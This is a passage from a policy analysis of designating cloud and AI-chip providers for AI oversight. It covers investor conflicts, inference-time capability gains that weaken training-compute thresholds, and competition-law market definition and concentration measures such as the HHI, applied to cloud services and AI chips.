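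A regulator must either impose costs on small providers or exempt them and leave a gap in oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described know-your-customer (KYC) requirements as burdensome "especially to small businesses". The Commerce Department had already ruled out an exemption for them when it proposed the rule, because attackers could use even a small provider to damage the wider network. Designating only the largest firms would spare the small ones, but a neocloud with no duties could then charge slightly less than AWS and attract customers who wanted to avoid questions.

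ITIF suggested choosing firms by their conduct rather than by their size, market power or replaceability. The government would exempt providers that had good security and cooperated with officials, and place extra duties on those that did too little. This would remove the reward for being lax. But the regulator could not identify the lax providers without some information about all of them, so even this approach would need a basic duty for every provider.

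### Providers that invest in their customers

Several providers train their own models or hold shares in companies that do. A developer that has to explain its next training run to its provider may therefore be informing a competitor.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to supply information about their AI partnerships in January 2024. FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, gives the publicly reported investments up to the following January:

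| Partnership | Investment |
|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13.75 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion |
| Google in Anthropic | $2.55 billion |

In return, the cloud companies received significant equity and a share of some revenue. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. The investors gained access, to varying degrees, to the developers' intellectual property, finances, customer usage figures and future infrastructure needs. Some partners could also place engineers in each other's companies. The FTC noted that all three cloud companies also develop AI models, and its staff warned that the companies might use what they learned to build competing products.

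The staff did not find that anyone had done so, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They stressed that their report was not a formal economic analysis and did not necessarily reflect the commissioners' views. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the staff report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. The staff report covers contracts as they stood in September 2024, before Anthropic began renting from SpaceX.

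The conflict is clear in that newer arrangement because SpaceX also trains its own models. If a law required SpaceX to report the dates and size of Anthropic's training runs, SpaceX's model developers could use those details to estimate the release date and size of Anthropic's next model.

Providers already know a lot about their largest customers. SpaceX, for example, knows that Anthropic rents 220,000 of its chips. The FTC's findings also suggest that some cloud companies receive far more sensitive information from the AI developers they invest in than a training-run report would contain. But those developers agreed to share it as part of deals worth billions of dollars. A reporting law could impose similar disclosure on a developer that had deliberately avoided such investment.

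A provider that has invested in a customer also has a reason to protect it. If Amazon reported a violation that forced Anthropic to stop training, Amazon could lose cloud revenue and part of the value of its stake in Anthropic. It might be stricter with a developer that competes with Anthropic. A regulator would struggle to tell whether a report was motivated by genuine suspicion or commercial interest.

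This is a particular problem for designation by market power. AWS and Azure, the two cloud services that the European Commission proposed to designate, belong to the two largest investors in the FTC's study. A neocloud that trains no models and owns no shares in its customers would have less reason to misuse a report or hold one back, but it would be less likely to meet a market-power test.

A government could keep most of the sensitive information away from the provider. The developer would send its plans directly to the regulator, which would tell the provider only how much compute the developer may use. The provider would report any usage above that amount. A law could also forbid the staff who handle these reports from sharing anything with the people who build the provider's own models. A provider that owns shares in the developer would still have a reason to overlook excess usage, so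 an outside auditor would need to inspect the provider's records periodically.

### Models that improve after training

Laws based on training compute rely on the assumption that more compute produces a more capable model. In early 2025 Caputo argued that this link might be weakening. Several leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. They were turning to "reasoning" models, which do more computation each time they answer a question. Caputo acknowledged that other experts disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit, and developers have since continued to rent larger clusters. But those clusters also run finished models, so their growth does not resolve the disagreement.

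Computation after training can raise a model's performance, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem and select the best one. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe a small Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters that used a technique of this kind to perform as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Outside developers can also add abilities by connecting a model to software tools or giving it specialised data.

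A developer could use these methods to stay below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in one design might require only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that did much more work per answer. If this were possible, a cluster of 758 H100s running at 40% of rated speed could complete the training in under three weeks, using a tenth of the compute that creates the EU's presumption and a hundredth of California's threshold.

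Some evidence also suggests that large training runs still matter. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known examples of these improvements started from a model at or near the frontier. One is Big Sleep, a Google system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability by combining a language model with programming tools. Better tools can make a strong model more dangerous, but a weak model with the same tools may still be less capable. Goemans and colleagues therefore want to add other forms of oversight to model-based rules, and Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful first filter.

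The objection also weakens the critics' alternative of regulating developers. The EU AI Act and SB 53 both use training compute to decide which developers to cover, so a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would fall below their thresholds as well as one applied to providers. But developer laws are easier to adapt. The European Commission can classify a model by its capabilities, and a developer can retest its model when someone discovers a better way to use it. A company that only rents out the chips normally cannot run those tests.

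Providers could still help oversee how people use models. Someone who wants a model to make millions of attempts at a problem needs many chips, and often rents them from the same companies that host training. The November 2026 export rule already counts the chips a customer can use, rather than the operations in one training run, so it does not depend on whether the computing happens during training or afterward.

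Heavy use of a finished model is harder to interpret than a large training run. Ansari points out that the customers who train models are usually large, identifiable companies running long jobs, while requests to finished models arrive in huge numbers, often from other software. A provider could look for unusual surges, such as those from a customer searching for security flaws in thousands of programs, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that harmful use would always stand out from legitimate work. When people use a model through its developer's own service, the developer is better placed to investigate than the compute provider because it can examine the requests themselves.

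Neither regulating compute providers nor regulating developers works well once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. Users can run the smaller versions on their own computers, without a cloud provider, and the developer cannot take the copies back. The last good opportunity to intervene is before publication, while the developer has the only copy and a provider can cut off the compute if the developer rents its chips.

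## What counts as one market for AI compute

Before a regulator can designate providers by market power, it has to decide which of them compete with one another. CoreWeave had 2% of cloud sales in the third quarter of 2026. AI-specific services make up only about a third of cloud sales, so if CoreWeave sold only AI services, its share of that smaller market would be about 6%. Its share would be different again in a market limited to the largest clusters. The market definition also affects a replaceability test, because a provider is hard to replace only if customers would not accept what the others offer.

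### The hypothetical monopolist test

Competition authorities often define markets using the hypothetical monopolist test. An authority picks a product, such as rented AI chips, and imagines that one company sells all of it. It then considers whether that company would profit from a lasting price rise of 5 to 10%. If so, the product is a market of its own, because nothing outside it competes strongly enough to hold the price down. If the rise would lose money because too many customers would leave, the authority adds the product they would switch to and repeats the test.

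Under the hypothetical monopolist test, customers count as lost only if they stop buying the candidate product altogether. A developer that moves from AWS to CoreWeave is still paying the monopolist, which is assumed to own both.

According to the CMA's *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025), the provisional decision in its cloud inquiry, authorities often use the test as a framework for thinking and don't put numbers to it. The calculation is simple, though, and it shows which evidence matters:

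Break-even loss of sales = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin)

The margin is the price minus the costs a seller would save by not making the sale. Call the price rise *t*, the margin *m* and the share of sales lost *L*, with *t* and *m* as fractions of the original price. The company earns *m* on each unit before the rise and *m* + *t* afterwards, but keeps only 1 − *L* of its sales. Profit is unchanged when (*m* + *t*) × (1 − *L*) = *m*, which rearranges to *L* = *t* ÷ (*t* + *m*).

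Suppose, with invented figures, that the monopolist rents out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each and saves $1 an hour for each chip left idle. It earns $1 an hour per chip, a 50% margin, or $1,000 an hour in total. If it raises the price by 10% to $2.20, it earns $1.20 per chip and needs about 833 rentals to make the same profit. The increase is therefore profitable only if the monopolist loses less than about 16.7% of its sales.

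| Margin (invented) | Break-even loss for a 5% rise | Break-even loss for a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 11.1% |

The right margin to use depends on the time period. Over a few months, a provider that has already bought its chips saves little more than electricity when a chip sits idle, so its margin is high. Over several years, it can also avoid buying replacements, so its margin is much lower. The longer period is usually the better choice because the test concerns a lasting price rise.

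A high margin makes the break-even loss small, but that alone doesn't show that the price rise would fail or that the market is wide. A provider with spare chips and an 80% margin would normally cut its price if that would bring in many more customers. If it keeps the price high, it probably expects few customers to move over a small difference. An authority therefore needs evidence of what customers would do, as well as the margin.

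### All cloud infrastructure

A single owner of every public cloud could probably profit from raising prices by 5 to 10%. The obvious alternative for a business is to run its own servers, and AWS told the CMA that this competes strongly with the cloud. AWS cited a survey of organisations that had moved work away from the largest public clouds, in which 65% had moved it to their own premises.

The CMA gave the survey little weight. A company that had moved one small task counted as much as one that had moved everything, and some companies had moved work because it never suited the cloud. Neither kind of move shows what customers would do if prices rose. When the CMA asked large customers directly, most said their own servers or a private cloud would be a poor substitute.

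All cloud infrastructure is too broad a market for AI training. If the rent for AI chips alone rose by 10%, a developer could not save money by moving to the ordinary processors (CPUs) that run most cloud services. One developer told the CMA that it had once used CPUs but had to switch to graphics processors (GPUs) as its models became more complex. In its comments on the inquiry, the GW Competition & Innovation Lab argued more generally that an authority can divide cloud services into narrower markets, because they include both substitutes and products that customers use together.

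Authorities sometimes put different products in one market because the same suppliers can easily provide all of them. The CMA grouped ordinary computing, storage and networking partly for this reason, although customers cannot use storage in place of computing. It could not include AI chips in that market. AI chips had remained scarce while providers had spare ordinary computing capacity, which suggested that providers could not easily convert one into the other. Some specialist companies also rented out AI chips and very little else.

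The CMA's final decision, summarised in *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), treated AI computing as separate from the market it was investigating and noted that AI computing had few customers, mainly model developers. Its finding that AWS and Microsoft have significant market power therefore concerns ordinary cloud services. The CMA did consider AWS, Microsoft and Google strong in AI computing, and other cloud providers much weaker. But that assessment dates from July 2025, before SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

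### Rented AI chips

The next candidate market is the rental of AI chips, and an authority would have to decide whether Nvidia's chips form a market by themselves. The European Commission considered a similar question about chip sales in *Case M.9424* (2019), when Nvidia wanted to buy Mellanox, which made networking equipment. Nvidia argued that its GPUs competed with every other data-centre processor, including cloud companies' own chips, such as Google's TPU. It added that customers could rent cloud computing instead of buying GPUs.

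The European Commission asked customers what they would do if higher GPU prices made a cluster more expensive. A large majority said they would not rent computing power that runs on a cloud company's own chips. Some gave cost as the reason, while European universities and research centres also mentioned their funding arrangements and a reluctance to move data to non-European clouds. The Commission concluded that standalone GPUs for data centres formed a separate market. It excluded even Nvidia's gaming GPUs, partly because Nvidia's licence terms banned their use in data centres, which shows that a supplier's own contracts can help create a market boundary.

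Later cases defined markets in similar ways. The CMA (2021) found competition concerns in several global markets, including GPUs, when Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm. In December 2024 the Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a software company, but found that Nvidia was probably dominant in the global market for standalone data-centre GPUs, according to ICTbusiness' *EC Approved Acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*.

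The customers' answers in 2019 probably still apply to a university laboratory with software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, but they describe the largest AI developers poorly. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it could shift its next order towards whichever became relatively cheaper. The CMA also listed AI21 and Midjourney as users of TPUs outside Google.

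An invented example shows how this would change the result. Suppose that customers rent 100,000 Nvidia chips, the margin is 50%, and the monopolist raises the rent by 10%. Customers then stop renting 21,000 of the chips. They replace 14,000 with Google's or Amazon's, build data centres to replace 5,000, and do without the other 2,000. The monopolist loses 21% of its sales, which is above the break-even point of 16.7%, so Nvidia rentals are not a market by themselves.

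The authority then adds the chips that Google and Amazon rent out. A customer that moves from Nvidia to Trainium no longer counts as lost, because the monopolist now owns both. If customers would give up only 8% of the larger group's rentals, the price rise is profitable, and the rental of all AI chips is a market. If the software of the developers renting those 14,000 chips ran only on Nvidia chips, the authority would have defined the market as Nvidia rentals alone.

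Neoclouds belong in this market because they mostly rent out the same Nvidia chips as the hyperscalers. The CMA noted that Microsoft has rented AI capacity from CoreWeave or Lambda Labs, which are both neoclouds. An authority measuring capacity would have to avoid counting such machines twice, once for the company that owns them and again for the cloud that resells them.

### Large clusters for training

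A developer training a frontier model needs many chips in one place, so an authority could consider a narrower market of connected clusters with, say, 50,000 or more modern chips. Many small rentals would not be a good substitute, since chips in distant data centres are hard to combine for one training run. Older chips may also be a poor substitute. The CMA cites an estimate that building an AI model on chips behind the state of the art would cost at least 33 times as much, and a 10% price rise would not make a developer switch to them at that cost. However, the estimate rests partly on research from 2020, and the cost gap depends on how old the chips are.

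The main alternative to renting compute is to build a data centre. Most developers rent because building is expensive and complicated and their needs change quickly, according to the CMA, but the largest developers can overcome these problems most easily. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost about $1.75 billion a year, so a 10% rise would add $175 million. Interviews for the CMA found that the high cost of some cloud work, including machine learning on GPUs, had encouraged some customers to set up their own data centres. Meta has built its own AI infrastructure and reduced its use of cloud computing for AI.

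With so few customers, one developer's decision could change the result. If five developers rented equal amounts and one left to build its own site, the monopolist would lose 20% of its sales, again more than 16.7%. But suppliers can negotiate contracts of this size individually, so the monopolist could raise the price for the four developers that could not build and leave it unchanged for the fifth. British guidelines allow an authority to consider such customer groups, so the relevant market might be large clusters for developers that cannot build their own. A provider could then gain or lose market power because its customers' finances had changed.

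In these decisions, neither the CMA nor the European Commission defined separate markets by cluster size. An authority that wanted to do so could ask developers which suppliers bid for their last large contract and which they ruled out as too small or too slow. The answers would be better evidence than general opinions about whether one service can replace another.

### Capacity for running models

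Running a trained model usually requires fewer connected chips than training it. A company can divide its users' requests among several small sites, use older hardware, or rent Amazon's Inferentia chips. One cloud provider told the CMA that even CPUs could do AI work, although its example was a fairly small model. A company with a monopoly on one kind of chip would therefore find it harder to raise the rent for running models than for training them.

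Suppliers can also respond to a higher price. The owner of a training cluster can start serving users from it when a run ends. But small sites near users can't be turned into a frontier training cluster without new buildings, power and cabling. An authority could reasonably count training clusters as part of the market for running models, while leaving those small sites out of the market for training.

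A business could also stop renting chips and pay a developer such as Anthropic for access to a model. The CMA considered a similar alternative for ordinary cloud customers, who can buy a ready-made software platform instead of raw computing. It pointed out that independent platform companies rent computing too, so a monopolist's rent increase would raise their costs, and they would probably pass the increase on. Anthropic would be in the same position because it rents nearly all its compute, but Google runs Gemini on its own chips, so a rent increase would not raise its costs.

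### Borders and data rules

The CMA defined the markets for ordinary cloud services as covering the UK and the European Economic Area. Customers often use data centres in neighbouring countries, but many want their data close by to reduce delays or comply with data rules. Large customers gave data-centre locations and control over where their data is held importance ratings of around four out of five. None of them considered Alibaba, whose cloud is concentrated in China, a suitable alternative to their main provider.

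In 2019, the Commission found that the market for data-centre GPUs was worldwide. Every customer that expressed a view said that competitive conditions did not depend on a data centre's location.

Developers renting chips for training can consider distant sites, because a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter in a training run that takes three months. A British developer could compare sites in Norway and Indiana, unless its training data included, for example, medical records that it had to keep in the UK. Capacity for running models is more likely to have regional markets, because distance from users adds delay that matters to someone using a chatbot.

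Export controls have divided the market in a way the Commission did not have to consider in 2019. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre in Malaysia can rent 5,000 H100s to a British developer, but its chip supplier may need a licence if the customer is Chinese. An authority may therefore have to divide the market by where customers have their headquarters. A monopolist over all the large clusters inside China could probably raise rents by 10% without losing many customers to foreign sites, because those customers could not freely rent large amounts abroad. Some could still rent smaller amounts abroad, below the licensing trigger.

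### Long contracts

A long contract usually protects a developer from a price rise, but it also stops other developers from using the same chips. If a monopolist raised its prices tomorrow, a developer with a fixed rate until 2029 would keep paying that rate. The rise would affect only new customers and those whose contracts were due for renewal.

An authority could therefore measure everything providers have installed, or only what they are about to offer. The CMA looked at providers' revenue, capacity and new business. Counting new business would give little weight to Project Rainier while Amazon keeps the campus for Anthropic, and more weight to a small neocloud about to open a data centre.

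Some capacity would move in and out of the market. If Anthropic gave SpaceX its 90 days' notice, more than 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 could become available to other developers. An authority would have to decide whether to count those chips as already on the market, since SpaceX might instead use them to train its own models.

### Whether self-supply belongs in the market

Companies that own their compute can limit rental prices in two ways. A customer can stop renting and build its own compute, which counts as a lost sale in the test. An owner can also start renting out machines it used to keep for itself, which gives other customers another supplier.

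The CMA left customers' own data centres out of the cloud market because it expected too few customers to switch to them if cloud prices rose. That conclusion rests mainly on evidence from ordinary businesses, and a large AI developer may be more willing to build. An authority would need to establish how many such developers would build because of a 10% price increase. Meta's decision to build does not show that developers would respond this way to price, since a company may also build to control the design or get earlier delivery.

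How readily owners of compute will rent it out depends on what they would have to give up. Google already rents out some TPUs but uses most of them itself, so it might have to slow its own work to rent out many more. SpaceX switched from using Colossus 1 itself to renting it to Anthropic. This shows that an owner can switch a whole data centre to rental, but not that a 10% rise in rents would be enough to persuade one to do so.

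The choice changes every firm's market share. In the earlier hypothetical market of 100 units, suppose again that the largest firm is a developer with 40 units. It uses 30, keeps 10 spare and rents out none.

| What the authority counts | Size of the market | Share of a provider with 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| Only capacity that providers rent out | 60 units | 25% |
| Rented capacity and the developer's spare units | 70 units | 21% |
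| All capacity, including what the developer uses | 100 units | 15% |

The middle option, counting only the developer's 10 spare units, fits the test best if the developer would rent them out for 10% more. The 30 units it needs for its own models do not limit what other providers can charge, so counting them would understate those providers' market power. If the developer would never rent to outsiders, the authority should leave out all 40 units.

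What counts as one market can also differ along the supply chain. Google's TPUs may limit the price that Nvidia can charge Google for GPUs even if Google never rents a TPU to anyone, because Google can make more of its own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's. But a developer that needs to rent compute can turn to TPUs only if Google makes them available.

A developer that supplies compute only to itself has no rental customers to overcharge, so a market-power test would not identify it as a provider to designate, even though it may host a large share of frontier training.

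### When prices are already high

The test can draw a market too widely if sellers already charge high prices, a mistake economists call the cellophane fallacy. The name comes from a 1956 US Supreme Court case about whether du Pont had monopolised cellophane. The company made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but the court defined the market as all flexible packaging, of which cellophane made up less than 20%. Critics replied that customers considered other materials partly because du Pont had already made cellophane so expensive.

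The same thing could happen with compute. Suppose chips rent for $2.50 an hour but would rent for $1.50 in a competitive market, and a developer could run its own for $2.60. The developer would build if the rent rose 10% from the current price, to $2.75, but not if it rose 10% from the competitive price, to $1.65. An authority that tested only the current price would count private data centres as a strong competitor, although they compete only because the rent is already so high.

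The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns on cloud services substantially above their cost of capital, so current prices for ordinary cloud may well be above competitive levels. Judging alternatives against inflated prices makes them look better than they would at competitive prices. The CMA's conclusion that most customers would not return to their own servers is therefore stronger, because it holds even at high prices.

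With AI chips, it matters which company charges the high price. Nvidia's high prices, which give it a gross margin of about 75%, may make Google's and Amazon's chips look like closer substitutes than they would be if Nvidia charged less. They don't make building a data centre look like a better alternative to renting than it is, because a developer that builds its own usually has to buy Nvidia's chips too, so Nvidia's prices raise the cost of both.

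Prices can also be hard to interpret when a provider has invested in its customer. If Amazon charged Anthropic 10% more to rent chips but also invested more in it, Anthropic might have no reason to leave. An authority that looked only at the rent could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no alternatives.

### When capacity is rationed

A shortage can have the opposite effect and make markets look too narrow. Suppose a neocloud has rented out all 10,000 of its chips and has a waiting list for another 2,000 at any price up to 10% above the current one. It raises its rent by 10%, and customers return 1,500 chips. The neocloud rents them to customers on the waiting list the same day, so it loses no sales. If an authority tested this neocloud's chips as the candidate product, they would pass as a market by themselves, even if a rival had identical machines.

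The customers who stayed may also have done so because the rival had no spare capacity, even if its chips would have suited them. If the rival opened a new data center next year, the two companies could be competing closely again.

The CMA was more careful with evidence of shortages. It used that evidence to separate AI chips from ordinary computing, but did not treat each provider with a waiting list as a separate market.

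During a shortage, when prices are a poor guide, an authority could test the market with a hypothetical drop in service instead of a price rise. It could ask developers what they would do if every provider of Nvidia chips made them wait three months longer or pay a year's rent in advance. If many would switch to TPUs, the two types of chip probably belong in one market. The authority would still have to check that Google had spare TPUs to rent.

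### Training outside the market

Even if an authority avoided all these mistakes, the providers in its market might not be the ones a dangerous training run could use. The test depends on whether enough ordinary customers would switch if the price rose slightly, but a customer that wants to avoid scrutiny may accept much higher prices, older chips or a long delay.

Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP using 16-bit numbers would require about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of the chip's rated 16-bit speed. That is twice as many as with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. The run would take just over four weeks on 100,000 chips and more than nine months on 10,000. A company racing its competitors might refuse the smaller cluster even if the larger one became 10% more expensive. An authority could therefore properly leave a neocloud with 10,000 chips out of the market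 for frontier training, even though a more patient customer could complete the same run there.

The market could also include providers that matter little for training. If most customers used rented AI chips to generate images or answer questions, a neocloud with hundreds of small sites could have a large market share without a cluster big enough for a frontier training run. Designating it might still help a regulator oversee how people use finished models, but it would reveal little about who was training new ones.

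A regulator could define the market to fit its purpose more closely by including every cluster that could complete a run of a given size within, say, a year. But that boundary would be based on what the machines can do, so a provider's share of the group would no longer show whether the provider could raise its prices.

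## What concentration measures and share thresholds would select

Once an authority has defined a market, it can calculate each firm's share and compare it with a legal threshold. Based on public figures for 2026, most of the thresholds in use would select few or no cloud providers. The strictest would select only Nvidia, which sells chips but does not run the data centres where its customers train their models.

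### Concentration ratios and the HHI

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest few firms. In the first quarter of 2026, AWS had 28% of the world's cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026). The three-firm ratio was therefore 63%, or 67% for public cloud services alone.

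The ratio does not depend on how the leaders divide their total. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) does, because it squares each firm's percentage share before adding them up:

HHI = (share of firm 1)² + (share of firm 2)² + (share of firm 3)² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400.

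The HHI describes a whole market, so a regulator can't use it alone to choose firms. Five firms with 20% each produce an HHI of 2,000. One firm with 44% and 56 firms with 1% each produce almost the same HHI, 1,992, but only the second market has an obvious firm to designate. Ranking firms by the points they contribute to the HHI would not help, since that gives the same order as ranking them by share. A rule that selected any firm contributing more than 900 points would be the same as a 30% share threshold.

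A law could still use the HHI as a first step, designating firms above a certain share only where the market as a whole is concentrated.

### Legal thresholds and their purposes

| Test | Threshold | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| US merger guidelines, HHI | Above 1,800 after the merger, with a rise of more than 100 | Presuming that a merger would harm competition |
| US merger guidelines, share | Merged firm above 30%, with a rise in the HHI of more than 100 | The same |
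| EU case law | 50% or more | Presuming that a firm is dominant, so that the rules on abuse of dominance apply |
| German law, one firm | 40% or more | The same |
| German law, a group | Up to three firms with 50% together, or up to five with two-thirds | Presuming that the group is dominant |

The American figures come from the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the Trump administration said in February 2025 it would keep using. The EU figure comes from a 1991 judgment against the chemicals company AKZO. Firms can contest all these presumptions, and a European firm with a market share below 50% can still be dominant if other evidence shows that it is.

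The American tests measure how a merger would change the market. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² equals *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. If AWS, with 26% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, bought CoreWeave, with 2%, the index would rise by 104 points. That rise would be large enough, but the combined share of 28% would be too low for the share test to apply. AWS could also reach 35% by winning customers without triggering either test.

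The European and German presumptions fit designation better because they concern a firm's existing position. But a dominant firm only has to avoid abusing its position. It does not have to file regular reports or check who its customers are.

Governments also revise these thresholds. The American HHI threshold was 2,500 from 2010 to 2023, and Germany's threshold for a single firm was one-third until 2013. If an AI law took its threshold from another statute or from agency guidelines, a change made for merger control could add or remove designated firms. Stating the figure in the AI law itself would be safer.

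### Cloud services

In the first quarter of 2026, the three leading cloud companies contributed 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421 points to the HHI. The other firms, which shared the remaining 37%, would add almost nothing if they were all tiny. They would add the most if there were as few of them as possible, but none could be larger than Google, the third-largest company, with 14%. Two firms with 14% each and one with 9% would add 473 points, for a total of 1,894. The three published shares are therefore not enough to determine whether the HHI was above 1,800.

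In the third quarter, the three leaders had 26%, 19% and 16% of the market. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each, according to ChannelNews. These eight firms contribute 1,342 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If no other firm has more than 2%, the rest add at most 48. Allowing for rounding in the published shares, the total is between about 1,270 and 1,470, well below the American threshold.

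Research firms disagree about providers' market shares. For the last quarter of 2025, Omdia put AWS at 32%, Microsoft at 22% and Google at 12%, according to TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026). Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gave AWS 28% for the same quarter. A 30% threshold would therefore include AWS only on Omdia's figures.

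The market totals differ too, at $110.9 billion for Omdia and $119 billion for Synergy. Multiplying each total by AWS's share gives AWS revenue of about $35.5 billion for Omdia and $33.3 billion for Synergy, so the two firms also disagree about how much of AWS's revenue belongs in the market.

In August 2025, Gartner, another research firm, put AWS's share at around 37%, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). Gartner was probably measuring infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning raw computing, storage and networking. China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba Cloud's China IaaS share hits 32.8% on AI demand* (2026) gives Gartner's IaaS total for 2025 as $222.2 billion, little more than half of Omdia's total for cloud services that year. Most of the rest of Omdia's total is platform as a service (PaaS), ready-made software for building and running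 applications.

The CMA calculated separate shares for IaaS and PaaS in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and published them as ranges. In IaaS, Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% and Google had 5–10%. Even the lowest of these figures produce an HHI of 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, so this market is above the American threshold. In PaaS, Microsoft had 20–30%, AWS 10–20% and Google 5–10%, and the HHI cannot exceed 1,800.

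| Market | Leading shares | Possible HHI | Firms above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cloud, world, Q4 2025 (Omdia) | AWS 32%, Microsoft 22%, Google 12% | 1,652–2,040 | AWS |
| All cloud, world, Q1 2026 | AWS 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | 1,421–1,894 | None |
| All cloud, world, Q3 2026 | AWS 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,270–1,470 | None |
| IaaS, UK and EEA, 2024 | Microsoft 30–40%, AWS 30–40%, Google 5–10% | 1,825–3,400 | Microsoft, AWS |
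| PaaS, UK and EEA, 2024 | Microsoft 20–30%, AWS 10–20%, Google 5–10% | 525–1,800 | None |
| IaaS, China, 2025 | Alibaba 32.8% | 1,076–3,230 | Alibaba |

No firm in the table clearly reaches Germany's 40% threshold. The CMA's *Summary of provisional decision* put AWS's share of IaaS at 40–50% in 2023, which would have met the threshold, but one more year of data moved AWS below it.

Alibaba's market share exceeds 30% only in China. Its share of IaaS was 22.5% in the Asia-Pacific region and 7.7% worldwide, so a regulator that defined a global market would not select it.

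TechRadar put the combined share of AWS and Microsoft at 55% of all cloud services in Europe. This figure is less useful for calculating an HHI, which needs separate shares, but the two firms would contribute at least 1,513 points, the total if their shares were equal. The combined figure would be enough for Germany's group presumption, which requires only 50% from up to three firms. Worldwide, AWS, Microsoft and Google also pass that threshold, with 61% in the third quarter of 2026.

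The group test is the only threshold in use that would select Google's cloud business on these figures. The firms could rebut the presumption by showing that they compete strongly with one another, but that would not reassure an AI regulator, because three providers can compete fiercely on price and still all host large training runs.

Passing a threshold also has no automatic effect unless the law gives it one. Microsoft and AWS each have over 30% of a highly concentrated market on the CMA's figures, but the CMA decided not to investigate either for strategic market status in cloud. On the same day, it instead opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026).

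### AI chips

Nvidia's current sales put it above every single-firm share threshold. Bloomberg Intelligence put its share of the AI accelerator market at 86% in 2025, unchanged from 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia faces its biggest threat yet* (2026). That share alone would contribute 7,396 points to the HHI, and the other chip companies combined could add at most 196.

Epoch AI's estimates are lower. Nvidia chips provided 62.5% of the AI computing power that major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google chips provided 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. These figures give an HHI between 4,551 and 4,698.

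Company revenues from mid-2026 suggest that the unit of measurement explains much of the gap between 86% and 62.5%, though part of it could reflect a change in the market between 2025 and mid-2026. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the three months to July, Broadcom took in $16.7 billion from AI chips in the three months to August, and AMD's data-centre business took in $8.5 billion in the three months to September. Nvidia's share of that total is 78%. The comparison is rough because the quarters only partly overlap, Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and AMD's includes ordinary processors.

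A revenue share counts each chip at its selling price, which for Nvidia includes a large profit. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom and uses many of them itself, so these figures count them only at what Google pays Broadcom. A measure based on computing power counts those chips at their full capacity.

Either way, the 50% presumption would select Nvidia but no data centre owners. Selecting Nvidia might help a regulator that wanted a chip seller to question its buyers, as the November 2026 export rule requires.

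### Renting AI chips

AI chip rental is closer to what an AI regulator wants to oversee, but no research firm appears to publish each provider's share of it. The nearest public figure is Synergy's estimate that about a third of cloud revenue comes from AI-specific services, which include access to finished models as well as rented chips.

By this estimate, a provider would need AI revenue equal to roughly 10% of the whole cloud market to have 30% of AI-specific services. AWS had 26% of the whole market in the third quarter of 2026, so it would reach 30% of AI-specific services if AI made up about 38% of its cloud sales. Microsoft would need about 53% and Google about 63%. The companies do not publish these splits using a common definition, so outsiders cannot tell which of the three would qualify. SpaceX would have only about 9% of AI-specific services even if all its cloud revenue came from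 AI.

Synergy Research Group put neoclouds at 5% of the cloud market in early 2026 and at "a substantially larger share" of that market's AI segments. The neocloud category is also a poor proxy for chip rental. Synergy's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* counts OpenAI as a neocloud and, mainly because of OpenAI, includes subscriptions to AI services in the category, so neocloud revenue can include chatbot subscriptions from people who rent no chips.

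Capacity figures are a little better. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that no one owned more. A 30% threshold based on ownership would therefore select no one. Together, the five largest owners would contribute at least 1,150 points to the HHI. However, these figures include Meta's chips and all the compute Google uses itself.

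### Choosing what to count

The CMA's *Provisional decision report* covers revenue, capacity and new business. An authority could also count the hours of chip use that customers pay for. A hypothetical market with three providers shows how much the choice of measure matters.

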